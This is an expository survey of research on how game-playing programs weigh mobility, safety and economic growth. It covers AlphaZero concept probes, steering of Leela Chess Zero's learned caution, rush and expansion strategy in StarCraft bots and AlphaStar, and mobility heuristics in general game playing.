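McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the numbers computed inside AlphaZero's network. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and a value estimate, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Between input and output are 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers.

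The researchers used concept probes, which are simple models trained to read a human concept from a network's internal activity. For mobility, the concept was the score that the 2016 program Stockfish 8 gives to one side's mobility minus the other's. A probe multiplies each number in a layer by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the sum comes as close as possible to Stockfish's score. The researchers trained such probes on 100,000 positions from recorded human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They measured accuracy by

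r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an r² of 0. The researchers repeated this measurement for every layer, at many stages of training, and for more than a hundred other concepts.

The board already contains everything needed to work out mobility, so a successful probe shows that the network has rearranged that information so that a simple sum can recover the concept. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's layers than from the raw board description. For many of them, accuracy began to rise after about 32,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes could read Stockfish's total score from the middle layers with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results.

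McGrath and colleagues also broke down the network's activity into recurring patterns, using a method that was given no human concepts. Some patterns matched the possible moves of the pieces. One in the first layer covered diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later layers extended it. Another, in the third layer, seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. The network therefore appears to calculate the information needed for a mobility score for both players. But it would need this information anyway to find legal moves and captures, so these patterns do not show that it rates a position higher when a player has more moves.

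### What predicts AlphaZero's value estimate

To study what the network values, the researchers tried to predict its value estimate from six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Their formula was

*v* = tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*)

Here **c** is the list of six scores, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the products. The function tanh then squeezes the total to between −1 and +1. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation, so a weight measures the effect of a lead of typical size, not of one extra move.

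Suppose the weight for mobility is 0.3 and *b* is zero. A typical lead in mobility, with everything else level, raises the predicted value from 0 to 0.29. If the other terms already add up to 1.5, the same lead raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95. The assumption that extra mobility matters less in a nearly won position is therefore built into the formula.

Material began to predict the value estimate after about 16,000 steps. Mobility, king safety and threats became useful from about 32,000, though another passage in the paper gives a range of 10,000 to 30,000 for mobility. 32,000 steps is only about 3% of the training run, although the researchers call this relatively late. Space became useful later still, and its weight stayed low. Imbalance, which adjusts the material score for particular combinations of pieces, contributed almost nothing.

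Mobility's weight is informative because the formula also accounts for material, threats and king safety, which a simple comparison of winners' and losers' moves does not. These scores overlap, however, so it is uncertain exactly how much credit each deserves. The low weight for space does not contradict the close link Slater found between mobility and space, because the two measures of space differ. Slater counted squares in the opponent's half of the board, while Stockfish's space score counts safe central squares in a player's own half.

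At about the same time, after roughly 25,000 steps, the network quickly came to favour opening with a two-square advance of the king's or queen's pawn. White starts with 20 legal moves, and has 30 after advancing the king's pawn this way or 28 after advancing the queen's pawn. Advancing the pawn in front of the king's bishop one square, which McGrath and colleagues use as an example of a poor first move, lowers the count to 19. But advancing the king's pawn only one square also gives White 30 moves, so a preference for mobility cannot fully explain the network's choice.

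The researchers warn that their probes measure correlation "and not causation in any forms", so a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. The value formula is weaker evidence still about how the network works, because it relates the network's output to Stockfish's scores without using the layers in between. Editing the board cannot easily establish causation either, because moving a pawn to give a bishop more squares, for example, also changes the pawn structure.

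Even if a layer represents a concept, later layers may not use it. In the fully trained network, probes for threats were most accurate in an early layer and much less accurate in later ones. The researchers take this to mean the network uses information about threats in an intermediate step, then discards it or stores it in a form the probes cannot detect.

### What grandmasters saw in the games

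Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training by looking at 100 games from each pairing, before he saw the other results. The 16,000-step version lost material to the 32,000-step version through bad exchanges. The 32,000-step version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated the sacrifices of the 64,000-step version. By 128,000 steps, the program judged attacks better and could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. His account is consistent with the fitted weights in placing an understanding of material before king safety, but mobility was not among the main differences he described.

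Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics (short forcing sequences) before slower positional play. Mobility is mostly positional, because a player may need many moves to benefit from it. In a test that gave his view slight support, the 64,000-step version was 365 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step version in games from sharp openings and 343 points stronger in games from quiet ones.

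The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan studied the finished program's games in *Game Changer* (2019). They emphasise that it would give up material to make its pieces more active and to restrict the enemy king. This is expert interpretation, and annotating games cannot isolate the cause of a win. A sacrifice may succeed because the attacker's pieces have more moves, because the enemy king has fewer, or because of a tactic that has little to do with either.

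McGrath and colleagues found some support inside the network for the related observation that AlphaZero judges material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's imbalance score became harder to read from the network's later layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out that people who study AlphaZero's games by eye tend to look for ideas they already know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the study that discussed AlphaZero's unnecessary draw, they searched the network for concepts without using human labels and taught some of them to four grandmasters. Such a search could in principle find a form of freedom that a move count misses, but it does not directly test whether mobility, as people define it, affects the network's choices.

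### Winning sacrifices that Leela drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) showed that the network in Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-like program, often finds a winning sacrifice partway through its calculation and then replaces it with a safer but worse move. This seems to conflict with AlphaZero's reputation for sacrifices.

The network they studied has 15 layers, and normally only the last one feeds the part that chooses a move. The researchers also fed each earlier layer's activity directly into that part, skipping the layers in between. This gave them a set of move probabilities for every layer, so they could have the layers play each other without search. The sixth layer had a rating of about 990, the eleventh about 1,080, the next-to-last about 1,670 and the full network about 2,270.

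They then looked for "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning first move is the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only puzzles that a weaker network found hard. They also required the full network to give each later winning move a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The full network solved 23,601 puzzles that passed similar filters.

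In one of the forgotten puzzles, the solution is a queen sacrifice. At the next-to-last layer, the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 57% and a quiet pawn move 9%. The last layer changed these to 36.0% and 36.1%, so the pawn move became the first choice.

In forgotten puzzles, the solution began with a capture, a check or a sacrifice 98.3% of the time, but Leela chose a quiet move 68.3% of the time. Leela's value estimate was better for the player after the correct move than after Leela's chosen move in 97.0% of these puzzles. The estimate gave the player an average winning chance of 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after the correct one.

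The network was still looking ahead in most of the forgotten puzzles, but something else overrode the result. Earlier research had found that Leela's network represents moves further along the winning line and uses them to choose its next move. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether it still did so in the forgotten puzzles by replacing the activity for the square where a later winning move would land. In 85.9% of the puzzles they tested, this lowered the odds of the correct first move by more than a similar change to a random square usually did.

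### Which concepts each layer favours

To find out what that was, the researchers measured which of Stockfish's concepts each layer's choice of moves tended to improve. For a layer *ℓ* and a concept *c*, they calculated

Δ*c*(*ℓ*) = Σ π(*m*) × Δ*c*(*m*)

where π(*m*) is the probability the layer gives to move *m*, Δ*c*(*m*) is the change that move makes in Stockfish's score for the concept, and Σ means adding up over all legal moves. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 14 − 3 = 11 points.

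Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. For most concepts, including many unrelated to safety, preferences changed erratically up to about the sixth layer, stayed fairly steady in the middle, and shifted smoothly in one direction near the end.

These measurements alone cannot show that caution caused the mistakes, so the researchers used steering, which means changing a network's internal activity while it runs. They calculated which change at the next-to-last layer would make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and added it at half the typical size of that layer's activity. Leela then solved 92.4% of 10,000 general puzzles, up from 88.6%, but failed 129 that it had solved before. With the same setting, steering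 recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that the researchers had not used to choose that setting.

Steering in random directions helped much less. The researchers also considered whether steering helped only because it made Leela play more captures and checks, which are related to the threat scores. Steering tended to work better for concepts more closely tied to particular types of move, but steering against concern for the opponent's threats worked much better than this relationship predicted. This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. The researchers do not know exactly how the network implements that preference, and they ran these causal tests on only one of Leela's networks.

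### Why caution is usually worth having

Leela's last layer adds about 600 rating points when the network plays without search, so its changes help far more often than they hurt. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad, and a player who cannot calculate the consequences is right to distrust them. Puzzles are unusual because their designers choose positions where a forcing move wins.

Search can correct the mistakes in the forgotten puzzles. The table shows how often Leela played the right first move in them, using either the full network or the move probabilities from one layer earlier.

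| Positions searched | Full network | One layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Without search, the full network solves none of the puzzles, because the researchers selected ones it got wrong. After a search of 2,048 positions, the choice of layer makes almost no difference. Search may also explain the apparent conflict with AlphaZero's games, since AlphaZero played them with search, which can find sacrifices that a network alone would not choose.

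### Safety is not the same as keeping options open

The safety scores in this study measure the protection of the king and the number and seriousness of threats, not the number of useful choices. They therefore don't show whether a quiet move preserves options, though it often looks as if it does because it keeps the player's pieces on the board and commits to little. A castled king on g1, with a rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, is usually safe but has only one legal move, while a king in the middle of an open board may have eight legal moves and be in great danger.

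A sacrifice that gives check greatly restricts the opponent. When Leela's last layer rejects such a move, it may be trading a large lead in mobility for safety. A player can therefore be cautious without trying to maximise freedom of action.

The evidence on mobility is mostly correlational. Stockfish's mobility score helps predict AlphaZero's value estimate, and the network appears to calculate where both players' pieces can go. Neither finding shows that a self-taught network chooses moves because they increase mobility. For safety, however, researchers have changed the network's preferences and found that its choices changed as a result.

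Sandmann and colleagues extended their steering to all of Stockfish's concepts, including mobility and space. Several concepts outside the safety group also helped Leela solve more puzzles, but their effects were smaller and less consistent. In each of 200 trials, the researchers used a random half of the puzzles to choose the best concept, layer and steering strength. The best concept was related to safety in every trial, and in 180 it was the opponent's threats at the next-to-last layer.

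Mobility may still matter to the network, because puzzles, like the test positions King used for Francesca, may miss an advantage that builds up slowly. A fairer experiment would start from quiet positions with level material, steer the network towards or away from mobility, and play the games to the end. The player's own mobility and the opponent's could be steered separately, since Stockfish scores each side before taking the difference.

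## Economy or early attack in real-time strategy games

Chess players start with all their pieces, but players of real-time strategy games have to buy theirs, so a larger income gives them more options later. Researchers have mostly studied StarCraft (1998) and StarCraft II (2010), in which each player starts with a base and a few workers who gather minerals and gas. The player spends these on more workers, new bases, technology or soldiers, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Both players act at once instead of taking turns, and each sees only the areas near their own units.

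Workers fight badly, so a player who invests in growth is weak for a while. An early attack, or rush, is meant to win the game during that time. Churchill and Buro explain in *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft* that a rush delays buildings the attacker will need later, but wins easily against an opponent who has neglected defence.

### When a worker pays for itself

In StarCraft II, a worker costs 50 minerals and takes 17 seconds to build. Times here are measured on the clock the game used in its early years, which ran about 1.4 times as fast as real time. According to *How to All-in more Efficiently as Terran*, a guide for players, each of a base's first 16 workers gathers about 42 minerals a minute. A worker therefore earns back its cost in 50/42 minutes, or 71 seconds, and the player breaks even 88 seconds after ordering it. Further workers have to queue at the mineral deposits, so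 the 17th to 24th each gather only 18 minerals a minute, and any more add nothing.

The player could instead spend the 50 minerals on a marine, a basic soldier that takes 25 seconds to build. The table shows how long a worker takes to mine enough minerals for marines, if the player spends all of that worker's minerals on them.

| Time since ordering the worker | One of the first 16 | One of the 17th to 24th |
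|---|---|---|
| Worker has earned back its cost | 88 seconds | 184 seconds |
| First marine is ready | 113 seconds | 209 seconds |
| Second marine is ready | 185 seconds | 375 seconds |

Suppose the base has ten workers. If an attack will arrive in 100 seconds, the player should buy the marine, because a new worker would not earn enough to buy one in time. If the attack will arrive in 150 seconds, either choice provides one marine, but buying the worker also leaves the player with a worker. By 200 seconds, the worker will have earned enough for two marines. With 20 workers at the base, the marine is the better defence against any attack in the next 209 seconds.

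A new base takes longer to pay off. It costs this player 400 minerals and takes 100 seconds to build. If the old base has 24 workers, moving eight of them to the new base raises income by 8 × (42 − 18) = 192 minerals a minute. The new base pays for itself 225 seconds after the player orders it. Until then, the player has less to spend on soldiers. The shortfall starts at 400 minerals, the price of eight marines.

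Saving minerals leaves every choice open but produces nothing. In *Game Guide*, an article from the game's publisher, Nebu advises players to always spend them, even if they end up with more production buildings than they need.

A rush can also hurt the attacker's own economy, especially if the attacker sends workers along to fight. Taking eight of 24 workers from the mineral deposits lowers income by 144 minerals a minute, and taking eight more lowers it by another 336. If the attack fails, the attacker may not have enough income to recover.

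### Why no fixed balance is best

Churchill and Kelly (2019), in *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results*, describe a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Rushing beats expanding, because the attacker's soldiers arrive before the new base has returned the resources spent on it. Expanding beats defending, because defences against an attack that never comes bring in no income. Defending beats rushing, because fixed defences help the defender stop the attack, and the attacker has given up growth to make it.

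Players therefore have to be unpredictable. Suppose the strategies have these chances of winning:

| Player's strategy | Against rush | Against expand | Against defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Expand | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Defend | 70% | 40% | 50% |

An opponent who knows that a player always expands can rush and win 80% of the time. To prevent this, the player should rush one time in six, expand one time in three and defend half the time. Every strategy wins exactly 50% of the time against that mixture. The rush has the most one-sided matchup in the table, but the player uses it least because opponents have to defend so often. The threat of an early attack can therefore slow growth even in games where nobody rushes.

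Churchill and Kelly found a similar cycle among the top ten programs in a 2017 competition. The first-placed program beat the second, which beat the tenth, and so on through all ten until the seventh beat the first. They found no real cycle in 2019.

### What scouting is worth

Players send out a worker or soldier to see what the opponent is building. A worker that scouts for two minutes gathers 84 fewer minerals, which is less than it takes to build two marines.

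In the example above, if the opponent is equally likely to choose each strategy, a player who chooses blindly can win at most 53% of the time. A player who knew the opponent's strategy in advance could win 70%. But a scout takes time to cross the map, and by then it may be too late to rush. If the player can only expand or defend after scouting, the chance of winning is 60%. Waiting is still worthwhile, because the information is worth more than the option to rush.

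Liquipedia, an online encyclopedia of competitive games, lists some of the clues. A building that an opponent places early near a player's second base site may be the start of a "cannon rush", an attack using defensive cannons. If a Terran opponent builds a second base before anything else, the player can rule out some early attacks. Waiting to learn more also helps in chess and Go, but there the opponent cannot hide moves already made.

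Programs can use scouting in the same way. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018) describes a program that could switch during a game between 25 build orders, or planned sequences of purchases. Some produced many weak soldiers early, while others invested in buildings and upgrades for a stronger army later. No build order was best against all the others, so the program had to switch if it had started with one that did badly against the opponent's.

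### Searching for a build order

Churchill and Buro's program takes a goal, such as producing six marines, and searches for the fastest way to reach it. It simulates the income from workers, skips ahead to when it can start the next purchase, and abandons any sequence that cannot beat the best one found so far. The researchers compared its plans with those in 100 games by professionals and other strong players. For plans lasting up to about four minutes, the program's were at least as fast in 90% of cases. But the program ignores the opponent and does not choose its own goal.

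Churchill, Buro and Kelly, in *Robust Continuous Build-Order Optimization in StarCraft*, show why aiming for a large army later is risky. They measured an army by the resources spent on it and looked for the plan that produced the largest army about three minutes into the game. The best plan bought workers first, then production buildings, and most of its soldiers near the end. About 40 seconds before the target time, its army was worth 100, while a plan aimed at that earlier moment could have produced one worth 300. An opponent who attacked then would have had a large advantage.

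Their solution was to add up the army's value over the whole period. Suppose one plan has no army for the first two minutes and an army worth 600 in the third. Another has armies worth 200, 300 and 500 in the same three minutes. The first plan scores 600 and the second 1,000, although the second ends with the smaller army.

With this method, the StarCraft program UAlbertaBot raised its win rate against the ten best programs from 2017 from 27.66% to 37.19%. Against the top five, its win rate rose from 14.42% to 32.80%. The old version used hand-written rules to choose its goals, so some of the improvement may have come from better choices of soldiers. Both versions also attacked with their first soldiers immediately, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work for a program that builds a large economy first.

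### How often rushes won competitions

Many competition programs, or bots, have several strategies and learn which to use from earlier games against the same opponent. *AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* describes one such bot, AIUR, which has six strategies. Against tscmoo, the winner of that year's AIIDE competition, AIUR lost all 19 games in which it tried a surprise attack, a rush, a fast expansion or a long-term economic plan. It won 38% of 55 games with its "aggressive" strategy and 25% of 16 with its defensive one. It tried each of the four winless strategies only three to six times, so a few may have been better than their results suggest.

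Tavares (2017), in *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games*, built MegaBot, which chooses one of three existing bots to play each game. MegaBot did better in competitions than any of the three. Tavares and his colleagues also found that exploiting opponents who choose strategies badly is worthwhile, but that a player should keep to an unexploitable mixture of strategies against strong opponents.

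The competition results show that a bot built around rushing could be one of the best. ZZZKBot finished first or second in five of the six AIIDE and CIG competitions from 2015 to 2017, according to tables in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues. In 2017 it won both, with win rates of 83% and 82%. It had four rushes, all from a single base, and learned which worked best against each opponent. If the rush did not end the game, the bot went on to build more advanced flying units, so some of its wins came later. The results rank bots rather than strategies, so they do not show what share of games rushes won.

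Rushes probably did well partly because other bots adapted badly. Čertický and colleagues report that most bots chose a plan at the start and kept to it even if the opponent did something unexpected. A professional player beat ZZZKBot in 2017, but a single game is weak evidence.

Locutus won the 2019 AIIDE competition, taking 90% of its games. It mostly used strategies that built a large economy and simple soldiers, but occasionally made a surprise attack. PurpleWave came second with 89%, using both aggressive and economic strategies. An older version of ZZZKBot finished outside the top five.

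The length of a bot's games can also show its style. *AIIDE 2023* reports that UAlbertaBot's median win took just under seven minutes and its median loss just over ten. A bot that rushes typically wins quickly and loses slowly, because its chances of winning fall as the opponent's economy grows.

### AlphaStar's league

In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the top league for human players of StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate moves from 971,000 recorded human games, then trained against other versions of itself (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

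Ordinary self-play works badly in a game with cycles, because a program can learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat earlier ones. In a smaller test, programs that trained only by self-play won an average of 46% of games against the past version they beat least often. When programs played half of their games against past versions, with more games against the harder ones, the average rose to 71%.

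AlphaStar's full league also had "exploiter" agents, trained to find weaknesses. Some played only against the main agents, and others against the whole league. An exploiter could win with an attack that a prepared opponent would easily stop, and the main agents then had to learn to stop it. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 on DeepMind's internal scale. The test opponents for this rating included agents that followed particular human strategies, such as a cannon rush.

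DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of an earlier version, describes how strategies changed during training. At first, agents favoured risky rushes with cannons or Dark Templars, soldiers the opponent normally cannot see. Later agents dropped these rushes for other strategies, including building more workers than a base would usually have. Workers beyond the 24th add no income at first, but they can replace any that the opponent kills and start work immediately at a new base. Agents also learned to attack the opponent's growth by sacrificing two flying units to disrupt its workers.

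This history fits the idea that growth becomes more useful once players can survive a rush. But it is not independent of human opinion, because AlphaStar first learned from human games and its training penalised it for departing too far from human play. Little detail has been published about AlphaStar's economy, and Vinyals and colleagues' chart of the units that agents built leaves out workers.

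### Language models as players

Since 2023, researchers have also tested language models, which play from written descriptions of the game. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) includes standard openings suggested by Anthropic's Claude 2. Claude 2's opening for the Protoss, one of the game's three sides, builds a second base before the first soldier. This order probably reflects what people have written about the game. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) reports that most of the models in the 2023 study beat the game's built-in opponent at the fifth of its ten difficulty levels.

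*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes two sample games. In one, a model with extra training built up its economy and then attacked with a large army. In the other, a model without that training survived a large attack and then took the initiative. These examples show that the models can carry out both plans, but not which plan wins more often.

Some tests also make waiting less dangerous. *Orak* (2025) pauses the game while the model thinks, so an attack cannot arrive in the meantime. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) finds that no earlier language-model player of this kind learned from its own games in a structured way, and proposes giving models a memory.

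*TacticCraft* (2025) adjusts the tactics of a network that plays the full game, while keeping the network competitive. Researchers could use this method to test growth more directly, by making the same network favour growth or early attack and comparing its results against opponents that rush, expand or defend. This would separate the value of a larger economy from the skill of the player who built it.

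### Growth has to survive

A larger economy is useful for almost any later plan, because the same minerals can buy soldiers, technology or another base. But it helps only if the player can defend it until it has paid for itself. A player with ten workers at a base may be right to buy an eleventh if the next attack is three minutes away, and wrong to do so if it is 90 seconds away, even though the goal in both cases is to win.

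## Tests of the same measure across hundreds of games

The people who wrote chess, Othello and StarCraft programs knew their games well and could drop a measure such as mobility if it did not help. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must start playing soon afterwards, without human help. Its programmers do not know which games it will face, so they can supply only measures that are likely to work in many of them.

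*Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone, 2006) describes the first competition of this kind, which nine teams entered in 2005. A central computer sent each program the rules, written as logical statements, and set time limits for studying them and for making each move. The organisers replaced names such as "king" or "board" with meaningless words, so a program could not guess a game's strategy from its vocabulary. But the rules always had to define the legal moves, so mobility is one of the few measures that a program can calculate in any game.

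### Piece values from mobility alone

Pell (1993), in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, had proposed a similar challenge called Metagame. He argued that a programmer who knows the game in advance may do much of the strategic thinking, whereas success at an unknown game shows that the program did it. His program METAGAMER could play any game in a class that includes chess, checkers, Chinese chess and noughts and crosses. He also wrote a generator, described in *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games*, that produced new games by randomly varying features such as the board size and how the pieces move.

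METAGAMER calculated each piece's value from the rules. In a newsgroup discussion, *deriving piece values from mobility* (1993), Pell posted the values it gave to chess pieces when he switched off everything except mobility. For each piece alone on the board, the program added four numbers: the average and highest number of moves, and the average and highest "eventual mobility", which also gives credit for squares the piece could reach later.

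Pell's figures fit a rule in which the piece's own square counts as 1, each square one move away as 1/2, each square two moves away as 1/4, and so on. A rook can reach 14 squares in one move and the other 49 in two, so its eventual mobility is

1 + 14/2 + 49/4 = 20.25

The mathematician Noam Elkies pointed out in the discussion that a plain count of moves overrates the bishop, which can reach squares of only one colour. Eventual mobility accounts for this. A bishop has more moves on average than a knight, but the knight's average eventual mobility is higher, 11.8 against 10.9, because it can eventually reach the whole board.

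The four numbers add up to 5.6 for a pawn, 39.9 for a knight, 44.7 for a bishop, 68.5 for a rook and 95.7 for a queen. This is close to the traditional ranking, but a knight is worth seven pawns instead of three. The calculation gives a pawn at most one move and leaves out its chance of becoming a queen.

According to Pell, METAGAMER was competitive the first time it played each new game. It normally used knowledge besides mobility, so its results do not show how much mobility contributed. Pell also released software that let users set separate weights for material, threats and two kinds of mobility in each game.

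### Mobility and its opposite

*Heuristic Search*, a lecture from a course on general game playing, defines mobility as the percentage of a game's actions that are legal for the player now. If a game has 80 actions and 20 of them are legal, mobility is 25. The lecture also defines an opposite measure, focus, which is 100 minus mobility, or 75 in this example.

A program might seek focus because having fewer options lets it examine the remaining ones more thoroughly. Searching a million positions is enough to look three plies ahead if there are 100 legal moves at every turn, but six plies ahead if there are only ten.

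According to the lecture, it is also often better to restrict the opponent while keeping one's own options open. The sample code for focus, however, counts only the player's own legal moves, so a program that maximised this version would restrict itself. Neither measure works in every game, according to the lecture, which suggests playing a few practice games before the match to decide how much weight to give each.

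Kuhlmann and colleagues dealt with the same uncertainty by having their program consider both maximising and minimising each feature it found in the rules. These features included the number of pieces, the distances between them and a player's money, but not mobility. One game in the competition was "Nothello", a version of Othello in which the player with fewer discs wins. In later tests, a program that minimised its own discs won all 15 games against a program that searched without an evaluation function. The researchers had chosen that feature themselves because they knew the goal, so the result does not show that a program could have chosen it.

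Money was a less successful guide in "Farmers", a trading game for three players in which the richest player wins. A program that maximised its money won 11 of 25 games, when random play would have won about nine. Players can spend money on farms and factories that produce goods to sell, so a program that judges positions by its current money may invest too little.

A program can also derive the measure from the rules for ending the game. Fluxplayer, the winner of the 2006 competition, estimated how close a position was to meeting the conditions for winning and for ending the game. In *Fluxplayer*, Schiffel and Thielscher (2007) explain that this sometimes produced a mobility measure automatically. If a game ends when no legal moves remain, each move that becomes illegal brings the end closer. Fluxplayer tried to avoid the end until it had met the conditions for winning, so it favored positions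 with more legal moves.

This happened mostly in games where the description of the goal gave Fluxplayer no other way to tell good positions from bad ones. Fluxplayer did poorly in such games overall, although Schiffel and Thielscher believe the mobility measure helped.

### Clune's lottery

Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, combined freedom of action with more direct progress towards the goal. His program built a simplified model of each game from three quantities:

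- **Payoff** (P) estimates the player's final result, from 0 to 100.
- **Control** (C) is the player's lead in legal moves, divided by the largest total number of moves seen in a sample of positions. It runs from −1 to 1.
- **Termination** (T) is the estimated probability that the game is over.

The program treated a position as a lottery. With probability T the game ends and the player receives P. Otherwise it continues, and the player's prospects depend partly on control and partly on payoff:

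v = T·P + (1 − T)((50 + 50C)·S_C + S_P·P)

S_C and S_P are weights that add up to 1. They depend on how steady the two measures are, because Clune thought a quantity that changes sharply from one move to the next is a poor guide. To measure steadiness, he divided a feature's variance over the sampled positions by its average squared change in a single move.

One of his test games was cylinder checkers, in which the left and right edges of the board join and the result depends on who has more pieces at the end. The program gave control a weight of 0.659 and payoff 0.341. Suppose that Red has one more piece than Black, so P is 60, but Black has three more kings and therefore more freedom to move, so C is about −0.1. If T is 0.1, then

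v = 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × (45 × 0.659 + 0.341 × 60) ≈ 51

If T is 0.8, v rises to 58. Black's extra freedom almost cancels Red's extra piece early in the game but matters little near the end.

These values of T are hypothetical. The formula that the program found for cylinder checkers never gives a T above 0.083, even at the last step, so the score of this position would change by only about one point over the whole game. In the model, freedom loses value towards the end of a game, but in cylinder checkers the loss is very small.

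The program evaluated positions using steady features that predicted control, rather than by counting legal moves. It found these features beforehand by playing random games. In cylinder checkers, they were the players' leads in kings and in ordinary pieces, and a king predicted about twice as much control as an ordinary piece. The payoff estimate counts kings and ordinary pieces equally, so the program valued kings more highly only because of their mobility.

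In chess, the program found no steady feature that predicted the payoff, so it evaluated positions by control alone. The table compares the resulting piece values with the traditional ones and with those from METAGAMER, with each set scaled so that a knight is worth 3.

| Piece | Traditional value | METAGAMER, mobility only | Clune's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Knight | 3 | 3 | 3 |
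| Bishop | 3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Queen | 9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

Both methods ranked the pieces in the usual order of value without human advice about chess, which supports the view that much of a piece's value comes from its moves. But both undervalued pawns. The control formula includes a bonus for each empty square on a player's back row, where the pieces start. This bonus is worth more than five pawns, so the program would sacrifice five pawns to bring out one piece.

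In Othello, no steady feature predicted control, although mobility is central to good play. The number of moves depends on how the discs fit together, which a count of discs on particular squares does not capture. The program instead used a payoff estimate based on corners and edges. It valued the lower right corner more than four times as highly as the upper left, though the two are symmetric, so its sample of random games was probably too small.

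Clune tested the formulas against a program that scored each position as though the game had just ended. The scores are average payoffs.

| Game | Clune's formula | Opponent | Measures in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder checkers | 59 | 41 | Payoff and control |
| Racetrack Corridor | 100 | 10 | Payoff and control |
| Othello | 75 | 25 | Payoff only |
| Chess | 100 | 0 | Control only |
| Chinese checkers | 42 | 30 | Payoff only |

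Chess is the only game in which the advantage came entirely from control. The opponent there was very weak, because a program that ignores the pieces can predict almost nothing about the result from an unfinished chess position. The margin was smaller in cylinder checkers, where the opponent's method was much more sensible.

### One measure in 695 games

In *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, Matthew Stephenson and three colleagues used the Ludii software to run a far larger test, on 695 turn-based games for two or more players who can see the whole position. Each program searched two plies ahead and evaluated positions by a single measure. In every game, it played up to ten randomly chosen opponents, or combinations of opponents, that used other measures, and faced each at least ten times.

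They tested 13 measures and the negative of each one. A program using negative mobility, for example, preferred positions with fewer moves. For comparison, a "null" program scored every unfinished position as zero, so it could recognise only wins and losses within its search. The table shows the main results. "Sole best" is the number of games in which a measure had a higher win rate than all the others.

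| Measure | Win rate when maximised | Sole best | Win rate when minimised | Sole best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 62.09% | 181 | 39.88% | 12 |
| Mobility | 57.75% | 65 | 43.58% | 13 |
| Influence (distinct destinations) | 57.59% | 53 | 44.70% | 6 |
| Pieces near corners | 57.27% | 44 | 40.92% | 9 |
| Completing lines | 54.86% | 73 | 44.28% | 3 |
| Pieces near the centre | 54.53% | 37 | 44.59% | 13 |
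| Null | 48.52% | 0 | – | – |

Programs that maximised mobility therefore won about nine more games in every hundred than programs with no measure, and those that minimised it won about five fewer. This is good evidence that having more moves tends to help across a wide range of board games. But material helped more, even though this version only counted pieces, giving a pawn the same value as a queen.

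The study did not compare positions with equal material, so some of mobility's advantage may come from having extra pieces. The same is true of the corner and centre measures, which add up a player's pieces according to where they stand.

Mobility was the sole best measure in only 9% of the games, which slightly understates its usefulness because influence, an almost identical measure, was best in another 8%. Completing lines was best more often than mobility, although its average was lower. It presumably helps a great deal in games won by making a line and little elsewhere, whereas mobility helps modestly in many kinds of game.

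Stephenson and colleagues chose the measures mainly because they had been useful in an earlier system called Ludi, so mobility's high rank among them does not show how it would compare with untried measures. The search was also very shallow, and mobility may add less to a deeper one. Ludii itself normally uses Monte Carlo tree search, a more advanced relative of Monte Carlo Go that needs no such measure. According to *Ludii* (2019), the paper that introduced the system, this method works better when a program has no special knowledge of a game.

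### Which games favour mobility?

The published results do not list the 65 games in which mobility did best or the 13 in which negative mobility did. Games like losing chess, where having more moves can hurt a player, might be among the 13. Chance probably decided some of the top places. If a program plays 100 matches of a game, luck can easily change its win rate by five percentage points, and up to 27 programs competed in each game.

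Stephenson and his colleagues showed that the best measure depends predictably on the rules. They described each game by its ludemes, the basic units of rules and equipment from which Ludii builds games. They then trained a statistical model on 694 games and used it to choose a measure for the remaining one, repeating this for every game.

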